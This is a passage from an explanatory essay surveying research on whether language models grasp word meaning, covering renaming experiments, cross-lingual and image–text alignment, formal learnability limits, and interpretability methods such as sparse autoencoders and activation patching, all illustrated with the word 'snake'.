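| Words | True pairing | Rotated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Left, right, top and so on | 28% | 27% | 13% |

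GPT-3 did almost equally well with the true and the rotated pairings, and much worse with the random ones. Rotation leaves only the relations intact, so the model must have used them. The four versions of GPT-2 mostly did little better than choosing at random among the words in question. Even GPT-3's scores were modest, despite generous scoring that counted "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red".

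This design separates remembered pairings from conceptual structure more cleanly than the others, because the two would produce different results in the rotated world. Defenders of the relational view can point out that a text-only model had learned how colours are arranged and needed only a few examples to attach that arrangement to new codes. Their opponents can reply that the model attached it to the wrong codes just as readily, so nothing in the arrangement tied "red" to red. This is Putnam's shifted interpretation carried out in practice, although the words were still attached only to numbers in a text.

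Colours suit the method because they lie in a space with three measurable dimensions. Nobody has a comparable set of coordinates for snakes, and a similar test might have to rotate the names of many animals together.

### A new word that the model can explain

A prompt gives a nonce word its meaning through other words, but researchers can also give it a meaning directly by adding a new entry to the model's table of word vectors. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) describes a method for this called neologism learning. The researchers add a new word, use it in otherwise ordinary prompts, and train only its vector on examples of what it should stand for. The rest of the model stays frozen, so what the word comes to mean depends only on that vector and on how the model responds to it.

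*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) used the method to teach models new words for flattery, wrong answers and answers of a certain length. The researchers could then ask the model what a new word meant. The training examples contained no definition, so a sensible answer would show that the vector was connected to the rest of the vocabulary and did not just switch a behaviour on.

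In the best-known case, described in the blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, researchers trained a word on answers of a single short sentence and asked Gemma-3-4B for synonyms. One of its suggestions was "lack", which at first looked like a failure because they had expected something like "concise". But when they asked the model for "a lack answer" about how to make tiramisu, it replied with a few clipped words, ending in "Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Explicitly asking for a single sentence did not produce the same terse tone. The synonym also worked to some extent on another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

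The researchers call this a machine-only synonym. It shows that a description can work even if it seems wrong to people, and presumably one that sounds right can also be wrong. They therefore test each description by putting it into a prompt in place of the new word and checking whether it produces the same behaviour. When asked about a word trained on incorrect answers, Gemma described truncated sentences and missing words, which is not quite what makes an answer incorrect.

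Because the label is new and the model has to apply its meaning to a different kind of question, the method tests more than whether the model can repeat associations from the prompt. But the concepts in these experiments are ways of answering, which a model can display in its own text. A word for snakes would be different because it refers to animals, which a model cannot produce. The evidence from "lack" is also mixed. The model's use of that word agreed with its explanation of the new label, as one would expect of a concept, but neither matched what English speakers mean by "lack".

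### Planning with renamed actions

Renaming can also show whether a model reasons from the rules of a problem or from its familiar wording. Blocksworld is an old puzzle in artificial intelligence in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks, one block at a time. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues made a version called Mystery Blocksworld that replaces the usual words with misleading ones, such as "attack" for "pick up" and "succumb" for "put down". The prompt states all the rules, and a plan that solves one version solves the other once its words are translated.

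GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary puzzles and almost none of the renamed ones. The logic had not changed, so this was strong evidence that GPT-4 relied on what it had learned about stacking blocks. In 2024 the same group tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. O1-preview solved about 98% of the ordinary puzzles and 53% of the renamed ones. It solved only 37% when random strings replaced the misleading words.

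The last figure doesn't fit well with the idea that prior meanings cause the trouble, because random strings have none. Real words may be easier to keep track of than random strings, even when they mislead. The Mystery version had also been public for some time, so it may have been in the model's training data.

In 2025, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp ran a broader test of three leading models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, on several kinds of planning problem. With the ordinary names, GPT-5 solved about as many problems as LAMA, a strong conventional planning program. All three models did worse when meaningless names replaced the ordinary ones, but the drop was smaller than in earlier models. Models have been improving rapidly, and stronger ones have appeared since this test.

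Planning problems separate words from rules very well, because a program can check every plan and the names don't affect whether it works. They are less useful for separating words from concepts. Renaming does not affect LAMA at all, because it treats every name as an arbitrary label, yet hardly anyone would say that it understands what a block is. As Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas point out, people find it difficult to apply rules without regard to content, and computers became so useful because they can. Someone who had to stack blocks using moves named "attack" and "succumb" would probably make more mistakes than usual, despite knowing what a block is.

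## Experiments that rename words in training or match words to images

Relabelling "snake" throughout a training text would not change the model's behaviour, so that experiment is unnecessary. Renaming words in only part of the text is more informative. If every word in half of the text gets a new label, a single model has to learn English twice, and researchers can check whether it connects the two versions.

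### Two copies of English in one model

K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, made a copy of English Wikipedia and added a large constant to the code number of every character in it. This copy, which they called Fake-English, shares no characters with English but is otherwise the same. They trained BERT on the original and the copy together, without any information about which words matched. Then they trained it further, in Fake-English only, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was right 78.0% of the time in Fake-English and 77.5% in English, where guessing would give about a third.

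Fake-English also worked nearly as well as English when paired with a real language. A model that learned the task in English judged 72.3% of Spanish examples correctly, compared with 70.9% for one that learned it in Fake-English, so shared spellings contributed little. Word order contributed more. When K and colleagues thoroughly shuffled the sentences of both languages during training, the Spanish score fell to 62.5%, and the Hindi score fell from 59.6% to 43.1%. *Wine is Not v i n* (2021) reports that BERT also gave English and a renamed copy compatible vectors when the software split them into tokens of different sizes.

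Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, tried to break this link. They used a much smaller BERT and a simplified New Testament of 228,000 words, and made the copy by adding 2,048 to every token's ID number. Their score, from 0 to 1, measures how often the nearest neighbour of a word or sentence in one copy is its counterpart in the other.

| Change to the set-up | Score |
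|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Each copy contains a different half of the text | 0.25 |
| The copies share no special markers or position vectors, and no random words from one appear in the other | 0.12 |
| One copy has every sentence in reverse order | 0.01 |

The last result is surprising because reversing a sentence doesn't change which words are near each other. A table of word pairs, like the toy one for "snake" and "hiss", would be the same for both copies apart from the labels. BERT must therefore have used something more than word proximity to link the copies. Dufter and Schütze suspect that the model's small size also helped, since a small model has to reuse what it has learned. A larger BERT with the separations in the third row scored 0.00.

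Models that predict the next token, as chatbots do, connect the copies much less readily. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-type models on English books and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. With all the text in one copy, perplexity was 21.9. With half the text in each copy, it was 26.1, slightly worse than the 25.3 of a model trained on only half the text, all in one copy. Under the even split, matching words had unrelated vectors, with an average cosine of 0.02. When 90% of the text was in one copy, the cosine rose to 0.28, and training on the common copy improved predictions in the rarer one.

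In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) trained models of up to about a billion parameters on up to eight copies of the language. The models learned more slowly as the number of copies grew, and in one comparison eight copies made training take five times as long. The slowdown disappeared when matching words started with the same vector, so a shared solution exists, but ordinary training doesn't find it. The models could learn to translate almost perfectly from one copy to another, but in most cases they didn't learn the language any more efficiently.

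The newest study tested whether facts cross over. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They put each fact into the training text up to about a thousand times per copy, in varying proportions, and then asked multiple-choice questions. Their measure compares what a mention in each copy is worth:

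transfer from copy 2 to copy 1 = 100 × (accuracy gained in copy 1 per mention in copy 2) / (accuracy gained in copy 1 per mention in copy 1)

A score of 100% would mean that it makes no difference which copy a fact appears in. The table gives averages over both directions for a model with 360 million parameters.

| How the two copies are related | Transfer |
|---|---|
| No tokens in common | −2.6% |
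| Matching tokens share 20% of their vector | 8.6% |
| Matching tokens share 50% of their vector | 82.7% |
| Matching tokens start with the same vector | 78.6% |
| The 2% most frequent tokens are the same in both | 59.9% |
| Words from both copies appear together in 60% of documents | 71.8% |

The negative score is noise and effectively zero. A model about twenty times larger did no better, at −1.5%. So a model could train on a thousand texts in one copy that describe a certain snake as eating only eggs, and still have to guess what it eats when asked in the other copy.

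This counts against the idea that training on text automatically produces a single store of facts about snakes, independent of their labels. It does not show that "snake" is meaningless in either copy. A hiker may know some facts about adders and others about common vipers without realising that they are the same animal, and still understand both names. The hiker could find out when somebody points at one snake and uses both names for it, but a text-only model needs text that uses both vocabularies. The last two rows suggest that a moderate amount of such text helps a lot. Renaming only "snake" in half the text would be far easier for the model to handle, because all the other words would connect the two halves.

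The result also contradicts K and colleagues less directly than it may seem to, because their BERT was trained with markers common to both copies and occasional random words from the other copy, and they tested a skill rather than isolated facts. The result doesn't establish what happens in the leading models, which are much larger and train on text that often mixes real languages.

### Words without a fixed identity

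A model with two copies of English can at least learn what each label usually goes with. The models in *Lexinvariant Language Models* can't, because every token gets a new random vector in each text. Such a model must give a text the same probability under every relabelling π:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(π(x₁), …, π(xₙ))

For example, the model must assign "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" the same probability, because their letters repeat in the same pattern. The relabelling described earlier also swaps the matching rows of the model's tables. Here, a single model has to handle any labels without that change.

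The model can infer the labels as it processes the text. A proof in the paper shows that the average gap between its predictions and those of an ordinary model shrinks roughly as (d/T)^(1/4), where d is the number of different tokens and T is the length of the text. Halving the gap therefore takes a text sixteen times as long. In an experiment with 128 characters as tokens, the model's perplexity after 511 characters was 3.38, compared with 2.00 for an ordinary model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the gap closed much more slowly because most words in a short text occur only once or twice.

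The researchers also tested the model on English written in a simple cipher. In one text the letter "z" stands for "b", and Joe loses his "zat" in the wind. At first "b", "h", "c" and "m" all seemed possible, but further sentences, including one in which the zat flew "zackward", left only "b". Across 1,000 texts, the researchers recovered the cipher with 99.6% accuracy by the end. In a test with whole words as tokens, they built a passage set in a café and asked the model which of four things is a drink. It chose coffee, although the word had occurred only once before the question.

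The model had no fixed links between tokens to rely on. As with the nonsense passages, however, it may have succeeded by fitting the text to patterns of English learned in training. To read off the hidden letters, the researchers also had to train a small extra network on the right answers. The paper describes such models as one step further from physical things than ordinary models.

Having no fixed meanings at all is impractical, because a text would have to explain every word it uses. *Names Don't Matter* (2026) describes a transformer that treats only some symbols as interchangeable and can handle new ones after training. This is closer to how people treat names, since a reader will accept any name for a pet snake but expects "snake" to keep its meaning.

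### Matching two patterns without a dictionary

Deciphering works only if English has a distinctive enough pattern. Researchers can test this more directly, by taking vectors for the same set of things from two programs, for example one that trained on text and one that trained on pictures. They compute the distances within each set and hide which word goes with which picture. A search then looks for the matching π that changes the distances least:

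distortion = sum over all pairs (i, j) of [distance between words i and j − distance between pictures π(i) and π(j)]²

Finally, the researchers compare the result with the true pairs. Here is an invented example with four words and four pictures:

| Words | Distance | Pictures | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| snake, lizard | 2 | A, B | 7 |
| snake, frog | 4 | A, C | 5 |
| snake, owl | 7 | A, D | 6 |
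| lizard, frog | 3 | B, C | 4 |
| lizard, owl | 6 | B, D | 3 |
| frog, owl | 5 | C, D | 3 |

One of the 24 possible matchings pairs B with the snake, D with the lizard, C with the frog and A with the owl. Five of the six distances then agree exactly and the other is off by 1, so the distortion is 1. Swapping the snake and the lizard raises the distortion to 5, and the worst matching has a distortion of 51. The search finds the snake without any information about what the pictures show.

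Suppose a python and a boa replace the snake and the lizard. In both sets, they are 1 apart, each is 4 from the frog and 7 from the owl, and the frog and the owl are 5 apart. The correct matching and the one that swaps the python and the boa both have a distortion of 0, so no search can determine which is correct. Adding a fifth item could break the tie, such as an egg that is closer to the python than to the boa in both sets, because pythons lay eggs and most boas don't.

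A hundred words have far too many possible matchings to try one by one, so *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025) uses a method that finds a good matching but does not guarantee the best one. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), by Alexis Conneau and colleagues, instead transforms a whole space of word vectors at once. One program learns to map Spanish vectors into the English space, while a second learns to distinguish the mapped vectors from English ones. Once the second program can no longer do so reliably, the clearest matches serve as a small dictionary for improving the map. In the best case, 83.3% of the translations between Spanish and English were correct, about as many as with methods that start from a dictionary. The method also worked for English and Esperanto.

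Part of this success may come from word frequency. *A Survey of Embedding Space Alignment Methods for Language and Knowledge Graphs* (2020) points out that word vectors also reflect how often people use each word, and that the method exploits this. The Spanish word for "snake" might match the English one partly because the two are about equally common.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a method called vec2vec, which extends the idea from words to whole passages. It translates one program's vectors into another's through a shared intermediate space, without examples of matching vectors. Training imposes two main conditions. A vector translated there and back should end up where it began, and it should be impossible to tell from the intermediate vectors which program they came from. *Representing Beauty* (2025) notes that the programs' overall arrangements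 of vectors must be similar enough to translate, which suggests that they have more in common than which passages are close together. But both programs process text, so this method, like word translation, connects words only to other words.

### From words to pictures

Matching words to images addresses the question of understanding more directly than renaming words does. The psychologists Brett Roads and Bradley Love proposed in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (2019) that children could learn some words through such matching. Each concept has a distinctive pattern of distances to other concepts, and this pattern is similar in language and in what children see. On this account, learning becomes easier with more concepts, because each one adds distances that rule out wrong matches. For example, the distance to "egg" helps distinguish "python" from "boa."

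Colour allows a more precise comparison. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared models' vectors for colour words with a colour space in which distance reflects how different two colours look to people. The correspondence was significant, and closer for warm colours than for cool ones. They considered a perfect match unlikely, because many things besides perception influence how people use colour words.

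Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models trained on different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. They named the idea after Plato's cave because they see a photograph of a snake and a sentence about it as two shadows of the same thing. As evidence, they took Wikipedia pictures with their captions and counted the neighbours that image and language models shared, as in the experiment that asked Qwen3 models to imagine seeing a scene. The better a language model was at predicting text, the better it agreed with image models. They also acknowledge a limit, that some senses carry information others lack, as sight does with colour.

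Critics have since questioned how detailed this agreement is. Huh and colleagues used only 1,024 pictures, so a picture's nearest neighbours were often not very similar to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) drew neighbours from 15 million pictures and captions, and the share of matching neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is far above chance, but pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored at least 0.35 in comparable tests.

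Image models and language models group items differently when they have more to choose from. Given a photograph of a coiled green python, an image model might pick other coiled green snakes, while a language model might pick captions about pythons in any position. Both choices are sensible. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, agreement stayed about the same however large the collection was. They conclude that the models share broad categories but not a detailed arrangement. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words. More capable language models didn't reliably increase it, since recent ones no longer followed the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

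Another criticism is that larger models can get higher similarity scores merely because they are larger, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They shuffled the pairs to measure the scores produced by chance. After they corrected for these, the agreement in overall arrangement largely disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains, models increasingly agree on which items are close, but not on how close they are. This matters for the search described above, which relies on distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed the overall agreement because it was applied to the best score among many layers. They regard the question as open.

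*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that, by one measure of overall similarity, untrained language models were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). At least some of the resemblance between models must therefore come from how engineers build them rather than from what they have learned about the world.

The newest result, from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), is more favourable to Huh and colleagues. For each word, the researchers found the direction in a language model's internal activity that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They did the same for the labels of an image classifier. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, also roughly aligned the two sets of directions for words left out of the fitting. When the researchers rotated a word's vector into an image generator, the object in the generated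 picture changed. This effect would be difficult to get if the two arrangements had nothing in common.

The evidence suggests that "snake" has roughly the same position in representations learned from text as snakes have in representations learned from images, nearer to lizards than to kettles. That may be enough to match the word to images of snakes when the alternatives are other common nouns, but probably not to tell similar green snakes apart.

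### Who holds both spaces

All these matches require someone who already has vectors for both the words and the pictures. In these experiments, the researchers had both, ran the search and checked the answers. For the rotation, and for the comparisons by Huh and colleagues, they also had to supply known pairs. A text-only model has only the word vectors, so it has nothing to match them with, however distinctive their pattern may be.

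Defenders of the relational view can accept this. They argue that the search adds no information about snakes, so if it finds the right picture, the pattern of words must already have contained enough information to identify it. On this view, the model is like someone who has studied a good map of a town they have never visited and could find their way on arrival.

Their opponents can reply, as in the case of the unread diary, that a fit has no effect until somebody uses it. In their view, the researchers connect the word to snakes by doing the matching. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) likewise argues, against Huh and colleagues, that a correlation between two spaces does not determine what either represents. It recommends examining what a system does with its representations in a task.

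The study of renamed copies by Gaber and colleagues bears on this dispute because their model had both spaces. The model arranged the two copies of English similarly, but the vectors of matching words were unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.012, where 0 is chance. When the researchers fitted a simple map on 80% of the matching words and applied it to the rest, the similarity rose to 0.56. The map recovered much of the correspondence, but training had not led the model to use it. Gaber and colleagues argue that this challenges the assumption that models trained on several kinds of data will naturally connect them.

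That is a reason to be careful with the map comparison. Someone who arrives in the town still has to work out where they are on the map, and these models did not do the equivalent by themselves. Supporters of the relational view can answer that the information was still present, as they had claimed. In practice, models that process both text and images can learn the correspondence from captioned pictures, so they don't need to find it from the patterns alone.

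### What mathematicians can prove about text

Unlike experiments on particular models, proofs can set limits that apply to any learner. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) starts from the unit tests in the debate over Bender and Koller's Java example. A learner may ask as often as it likes whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. Merrill and colleagues say it emulates the meaning if it can represent each expression in a way that shows which others have the same value.

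If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, a learner can always succeed. In the proof, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each has the same value as the expression, and stops at the first that does. It then represents the expression by that string's position in the list. If short strings come first, "2+6" and "5+3" both get the position of "8".

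A learner may fail if values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of small programming languages that differ only in the value of M, which may be infinite. Programs in these languages check whether a number n is less than M. A learner might find that every n up to a million is less than M, but M could still be a million and one. No learner can establish that M is infinite by asking a finite number of questions, so none can succeed for the whole family.

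English is more like the second case, since "adder" means one snake in Yorkshire and another in parts of the United States. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claim about natural language, although they expect it to be harder than code. Their positive result also doesn't establish reference. A learner could work out that "adder" and "common viper" have the same value in British English without having any connection to the animal, because it stores only the position of another string.

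*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) tested the idea on trained models. The models learned to emulate meaning in artificial languages whose expressions had fixed values, but did worse when the values depended on context. The paper also proves that English expressions do not all have fixed values, using sentences about what people believe. "Ravi believes there is an adder in the shed" may be true while "Ravi believes there is a common viper in the shed" is false, if Ravi doesn't know that they are the same snake. The models of the time represented such differences poorly, but this is weak evidence about current models.

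A newer paper, *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026), proves a limit on how accurately anyone can recover what a speaker meant on a particular occasion from text without its context. "There's a snake in your boot" could be a warning or a joke, and a learner that has only the sentence can't tell which. Unlike the result about M, this limit is a matter of degree, and researchers can measure it. It should allow more accuracy for an accident report that describes the boot, the snake and the bite than for a single line of chat.

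## Evidence from inside the network

A model's answers often don't show how it reached them. Suppose a model completes "An adder bit the hiker, who needed" with "antivenom". It may have stored a link between "adder" and "antivenom", or it may have connected "adder" with a general concept of venomous snakes and derived the answer from that. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine, later nicknamed Blockhead, that holds an enormous table of inputs with a sensible output for each. It could hold a conversation about snakes by looking up every reply. No real model has room for such a table, but a model could still look up some answers and work out others.

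Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found evidence of both in a single answer. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, as it completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. One path inside the model led directly from Dallas to "Austin", and another went through Texas. When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A stored link between "Dallas" and "Austin" could not have produced that answer. The original answer would have been the same with either path.

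### How researchers find a feature

Most of a model's neurons respond to many unrelated things, so there may be no single neuron for snakes. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the network stores more features than it has neurons. Each feature has its own direction in the space of neuron activity, and these directions overlap a little. If the directions for snakes and kettles are 85 degrees apart, their cosine is 0.09, so strong activity along the snake direction also registers weakly along the kettle direction. The overlap does little harm as long as few texts involve both.

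A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate these overlapping features. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe three steps. First, researchers run the model on many texts and record its activity at one layer, which gives a list of numbers, h, for each token. Second, they train the autoencoder to rebuild each h from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) gives the formulas, here slightly simplified:

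a = σ(Wh + b)

ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + c

Each d is a direction in the dictionary, each a is the strength of the corresponding feature, and ĥ is the rebuilt list. The autoencoder learns W, b, c and the directions during training, while σ sets weak or negative strengths to zero. Training penalizes differences between ĥ and h, and a further penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of active features small, typically a few hundred out of tens of thousands. In the third step, researchers collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and work out what they have in common.

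To use made-up numbers, the activity at "snake" in "The plumber pushed the snake down the drain" might consist of 2.1 times a direction for the word "snake" plus 1.4 times a direction for plumbing, with no contribution from a direction for reptiles.

The dictionary may not contain the features the model relies on. Beckmann and Queloz list several known faults. A feature may not generalize to new texts, researchers may misread what its examples have in common, and some features are statistical artefacts. In absorption, a general feature fails to activate where a more specific one does, so a feature for snakes might not activate on "python".

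### A snake feature in GPT-2

Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features, has an entry for a snake feature in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model. An autoencoder with 32,768 features found it in the eleventh of the network's twelve layers. A language model labelled the feature "references to snakes and related terms". Neuronpedia also lists a snake feature that a different autoencoder found halfway through the same network. For each feature, the table shows the ten tokens whose scores it raises most. A dot marks tokens that begin with a space.

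| | Feature halfway through | Feature near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens raised most | bite, ·snakes, guards, ·snake, Snake, ·venom, atos, opus, oche, ·reptiles | bite, Snake, lings, pit, DEN, ols, boro, ·snake, pole, bit |
| Share of tokens on which it is active | 0.018% | 0.227% |

A token without a leading space can continue the previous word, so "bite" turns "snake" into "snakebite" and "pit" would make "snakepit". Near the end of the network, only one of the ten tokens starts a new word after a space, so the feature seems mainly to supply possible endings for a word that begins with "snake". The earlier feature also raises "venom" and "reptiles", which fit the topic. Judging by their strongest effects, the later feature is tied more to the word than to the animal, and the earlier one is closer to a theme. Neither list is clearly about the animal itself, and both contain pieces such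 as "guards" and "boro" that have no obvious connection with snakes.

The later feature is active on about one token in 440. Ordinary web text surely mentions snakes less often than that, so the feature must also respond, perhaps weakly, to many things its label doesn't cover.

These lists cover only how the features affect the output. To learn what activates the features, one could test them on sentences like those below. The sentences and the expected results are invented.

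| Text | If it tracks the animal | If it tracks the word | If it tracks a reptile theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The legless reptile shed its skin and slid away." | active | silent | active |
| "Snake the drain before you call a plumber." | silent | active | silent |
| "The gecko clung to the terrarium wall." | silent | silent | active |

GPT-2 small is old and tiny, and features in larger models can be much more general. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions in other languages and to photographs, and its strongest responses were all to that bridge. A comparable snake feature would respond to a photograph of a coiled python as well as to the word "snake", and much less to a slow worm, a legless lizard.

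### How researchers test what a feature causes

A feature that responds to snakes might have no effect on what the model writes. Steering tests this by raising or lowering a feature's activation while the model runs. When the Anthropic researchers held the bridge feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

Activation patching needs no dictionary of features. Researchers run the model on a source prompt, S, and store its activity. They then run it on a target prompt, T, and at a chosen layer j and token they overwrite the activity with what they stored:

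hⱼ(T) ← hⱼ(S)

The rest of the run proceeds as usual, so any change in the output must come from the copied activity. For instance, the source might be "The animal in the shed is a snake. Its body is covered in" and the target the same text with "dog" in place of "snake". If patching at the animal's name changes the answer from "fur" to "scales", the copied activity carried what the model needed for that inference. But it could still have carried the word rather than the concept, which is why Wang's patching experiment on redefined words could not fully separate the two. Translation offers a way to distinguish them.

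### One concept under several names

"Snake" and "serpiente" have different spellings and different tokens, but people use them for the same animals. Translation is therefore a natural renaming test. If a model has one internal concept for both words, that concept cannot depend on either word. The test is less strict than relabelling because the two words don't have quite the same relations to other words. Spanish also has "culebra", used mostly for harmless snakes, and "snake" can mean a tool for clearing drains, while "serpiente" does not.

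Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each case, features for smallness and for opposites together activated features for largeness, while separate features tracked the language. Of the 27 features the researchers had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three versions. In three interventions, the researchers changed the operation, the word and the language independently. Inserting features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, made the model give a synonym instead of an opposite, still in the language of the original prompt. Inserting features for "hot" made it give the opposite of "hot". Replacing the early language features changed only the language of the answer.

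They also measured sharing beyond a single sentence, using paragraphs on many topics and their translations. For each pair, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. In a hypothetical case where 100 features are active in each version and 60 of them are the same, the score is 60/140, or 0.43. Overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were highly specific to one language. Overlap was also greater than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts.

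These results have limits. The researchers traced the features in a simplified copy of the model, but intervened in the model itself. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are ones where it worked. To turn opposites into synonyms, they had to activate the new features at six times their normal strength. English also remained something of a default, since the features for largeness had stronger direct effects on English words than on French or Chinese ones.

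In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used patching to test whether Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, represents concepts separately from language. The source prompt had the model translate "book" from German into Italian, and the target prompt had it translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the activity at the last token of the source prompt into the same position in the target prompt, one layer at a time.

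| Layers patched | What the model then produced |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

In the middle rows, the output language has already changed but the concept has not, so the model determines the language before the concept. This order may depend on the task, because Constanza Fierro and colleagues found the reverse order when models recalled facts. When Dumas and colleagues instead patched at the word to be translated, they got the missing combination, "book" in Chinese.

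That result still allows for two explanations. The activity might contain a concept and a language as separate parts, or it might contain a "German book" that the model knows how to turn into a Chinese one. The researchers therefore averaged the activity for the same concept over prompts in five languages. If the parts are separate, with C for the concept and L₁ to L₅ for the languages, the average is:

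C + (L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄ + L₅) / 5

Averaging the model's activity for a concept across languages made the right translation more probable than activity from a single language did, apparently because averaging removed noise. If the concept and the language were inseparable, the average should have been unusable. Several other models showed the same improvement, including one with 70 billion parameters. The model could also write definitions from averaged concepts, and these were about as good as those it wrote when prompted with the word.

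The definition task drew on 200 words for things people can picture, including "snake". Dumas and colleagues did not test concepts that belong to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. The Spanish "culebra" would be a milder case. A model that mapped it to a shared concept of snakes might lose the suggestion that the animal is harmless.

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea beyond languages. The term "hub" comes from a theory that one brain region combines what people know from sight, hearing and words. In four models, English sentences produced activity more like that of their Chinese translations than that of unrelated Chinese sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. The researchers also applied the model's output table to its middle layers, as if the network stopped there. When Llama 3 processed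 Chinese text, its activity from about layer 17 to layer 31 was closer to the English word for what came next than to the Chinese one. The pattern was reversed in a model trained mainly on Chinese.

The shared space affects what models write. Wu and colleagues subtracted Llama 3's activity for "Bad" from its activity for "Good" and added the difference to the model's activity as it continued Spanish and Chinese texts. The continuations became more positive, and a difference computed from English words worked about as well as one from Spanish or Chinese words. In models that accept pictures or sounds, the activity for a photograph was closer to the activity for its own caption than for other captions, and the same was true of sound clips and their labels. In one experiment, researchers showed a model a picture with two colours and replaced its activity for one of them with the vector for a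 third colour's English name. The model could then report the third colour instead of the one they had replaced.

In the matching experiments, researchers had to connect words to pictures themselves, but here a single model had learned the connection and used it. It probably learned to connect words to pictures from captioned pictures, and to connect languages from text that mixes them. Such text also helped to connect the renamed copies of English.

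*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compared models trained on different mixtures of languages and found shared representations even when no language dominated the training data. A small set of language features in the final layers largely determined the output language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found many features that belong to a single language, mostly in middle to late layers, and these affected both the output language and how well the model performed. So a model may have one concept for "snake" and "serpiente" but still handle it less well in Spanish.

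### Whether a feature means anything to the model

Researchers choose which patterns to look for and what to call them, so a feature could match a concept of theirs without playing that concept's role in the model. In a comparison Beckmann and Queloz discuss, a program could learn to locate jet streams from a climate model's variables even if no variable stands for a jet stream, and nobody would conclude that the climate model understands jet streams. Similarly, any program that predicts text about snakes well is likely to contain something that correlates with snakes, whether or not it understands them.

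Their main reply is that a representation must help cause the model's behaviour, and the model's use of it must explain why the behaviour succeeds. Steering supports the first condition. It is weaker evidence for the second, because ordinary text never raises a feature to ten times its maximum, and forcing it that high can have effects that play no part in normal operation. Replacing Texas with California is more convincing, because the model's new answer was correct for California.

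A good snake test would similarly replace the features for an adder with those for a grass snake while a model answers a question about a bite. The advice should change from going to hospital to washing the wound, and nothing else should change. A model that passed would be using the feature as one uses a concept. Titus could still object that the feature tracks what people write about adders, since that would produce the same advice. The disagreement would then be about what the feature refers to rather than whether it has any role in the model.

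### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a grasp of how things connect, and distinguish three kinds by what the model connects.

Conceptual understanding means connecting different forms of the same thing, such as the word "snake", the Spanish word "serpiente" and a photograph of a snake. State-of-the-world understanding means connecting concepts into facts, such as that adders live in Britain, and tracking changes, such as a snake moving from the shed to the woodpile. Principled understanding means finding a rule that explains many facts. For example, someone who knows that snakes depend on outside warmth can explain why they bask in the morning, move slowly in the cold and can go weeks without food.

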